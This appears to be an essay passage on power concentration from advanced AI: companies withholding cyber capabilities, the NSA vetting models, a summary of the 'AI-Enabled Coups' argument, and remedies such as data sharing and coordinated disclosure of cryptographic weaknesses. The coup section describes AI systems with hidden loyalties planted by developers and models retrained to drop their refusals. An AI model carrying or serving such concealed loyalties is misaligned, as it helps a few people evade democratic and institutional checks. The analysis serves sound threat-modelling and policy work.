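Companies sometimes withhold part of what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The government can also keep a model off the market. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected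 or pulled back several.

A brief lead in inference can give someone a lasting information advantage. Someone who could read a rival's encrypted archive for a month could copy its contents and keep them after everyone else had caught up.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that exclusive access to advanced AI could threaten democracy. Its argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out illegal orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

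If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, a would-be ruler would need far fewer willing people. The leaders of an AI company or a government project might control systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They could run huge numbers of copies, all working for them. Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, and about secret loyalties that developers build in and others fail to detect.

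One objection is that a lead of a few months isn't enough, because the police, the army and rival companies would have AI nearly as good and could use it to defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues reply that the lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. Suppose a company is three months ahead and its AI doubles its rate of progress, while its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the company would be nine months ahead, measured at the old pace. This wouldn't happen if the rival's AI sped up its research just as much, or if both soon ran short of computing power.

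Another objection is that a company with a brilliant strategist still has no army, and armed forces may take many years to replace soldiers with machines they trust. A sudden takeover by a company therefore seems less likely than a gradual one by a leader already in office, a case Davidson and colleagues also consider. Such a leader commands the army and police from the start, and AI could help by replacing officials who would otherwise resign, leak documents or refuse to act.

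Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. That would be valuable protection against most users, but people with full control of a model might be able to retrain it. This protection would work better if several independent groups could inspect the model and none could change it alone.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The cryptography case does show that a few companies can have a strategically important capability for weeks or months before the public knows. But those companies told the government about it, which they would be unlikely to do if they were plotting a coup.

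### When a government has the data and the model

A company's leaders would also lack much of the information they would need to take power, such as where military units are and which officers are loyal. Governments hold this information, along with tax files, police records and intercepted messages. Better reasoning can make such records far more valuable, just as the stronger model in the document test got more out of the right pages.

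For now, different organisations often hold the data and the models. A company can't compel people to hand over their tax returns, and a government agency usually has to rent its most capable AI. This gives each some power to restrain the other. Anthropic used that power when it refused to let the Pentagon analyse bulk commercial data with its models, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, which makes it easier to combine their data.

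Encrypted messages show how data collected today can gain value from better reasoning later. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to decrypt once they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this risk. If x is how long a message must stay secret, y is how long the switch to safer encryption will take, and z is how long it will be before someone can break the present system, there is a problem whenever

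x + y > z

If diplomats' messages must stay secret for 10 years and their ministry needs 2 years to switch to new encryption, the present encryption must hold for 12 years. If a foreign government has been copying the messages and breaks the encryption in 5 years, it can read today's messages 5 years too soon. Only organisations that have stored the traffic and gained the means to break it would benefit, and the largest intelligence agencies are the most likely to have done both.

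### Matching remedies to advantages

Where the advantage comes from exclusive data, regulators can require companies to share it. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires dominant search engines to give rivals anonymised data about searches and clicks on fair terms. Rare searches are the most likely to identify someone, but they may also be the ones rivals need most, since rivals already have plenty of data on common searches. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained in 2024 that Google's proposed dataset left out about 99% of queries.

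Sharing data also lets more companies infer private facts about people. It wouldn't have helped anyone catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptography, because the algorithms were already public. The Act's sharing duties don't apply to data held by intelligence agencies.

Wider access to models is a more direct remedy for an advantage in reasoning. It could let independent researchers look for the same weaknesses and let a parliament or court check a government's claims. But access to a model doesn't provide the computing power to run thousands of copies, or the private data to run them on. Wider access can also help attackers. Giving trusted testers access first, as OpenAI planned with Astra, reduces that risk but lets the company decide whom to trust. Davidson and colleagues favour spreading access to the most dangerous capabilities among several independent groups, so that no single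 group has them all.

Disclosing a dangerous capability to governments lets officials prepare before it spreads, but it doesn't inform the public and can give an intelligence agency a new weapon. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models properly and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, but breaking codes is also part of its job. Soghoian argues that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies involved in these decisions. Governments that aren't close American allies may not learn of the findings until they are public.

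Coordinated release means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. It suits the cryptography findings fairly well because replacement standards already exist. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, which makes it important to build systems whose algorithms engineers can easily replace.

Even a careful announcement reveals to rivals that there are weaknesses to find, and Soghoian describes outside experts trying to infer what they are from the NSA's guidance. He also fears that people with too few facts will panic and rush the upgrade, causing outages. Waiting longer would avoid some of these problems but give others more time to find the weaknesses and use them secretly.

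Coordinated release can't protect messages that someone has already copied, or old devices that nobody can update. It also deals with only one discovery at a time. After engineers replace the vulnerable algorithms, Anthropic and OpenAI will still have the models that found the weaknesses, and better models to search for others.
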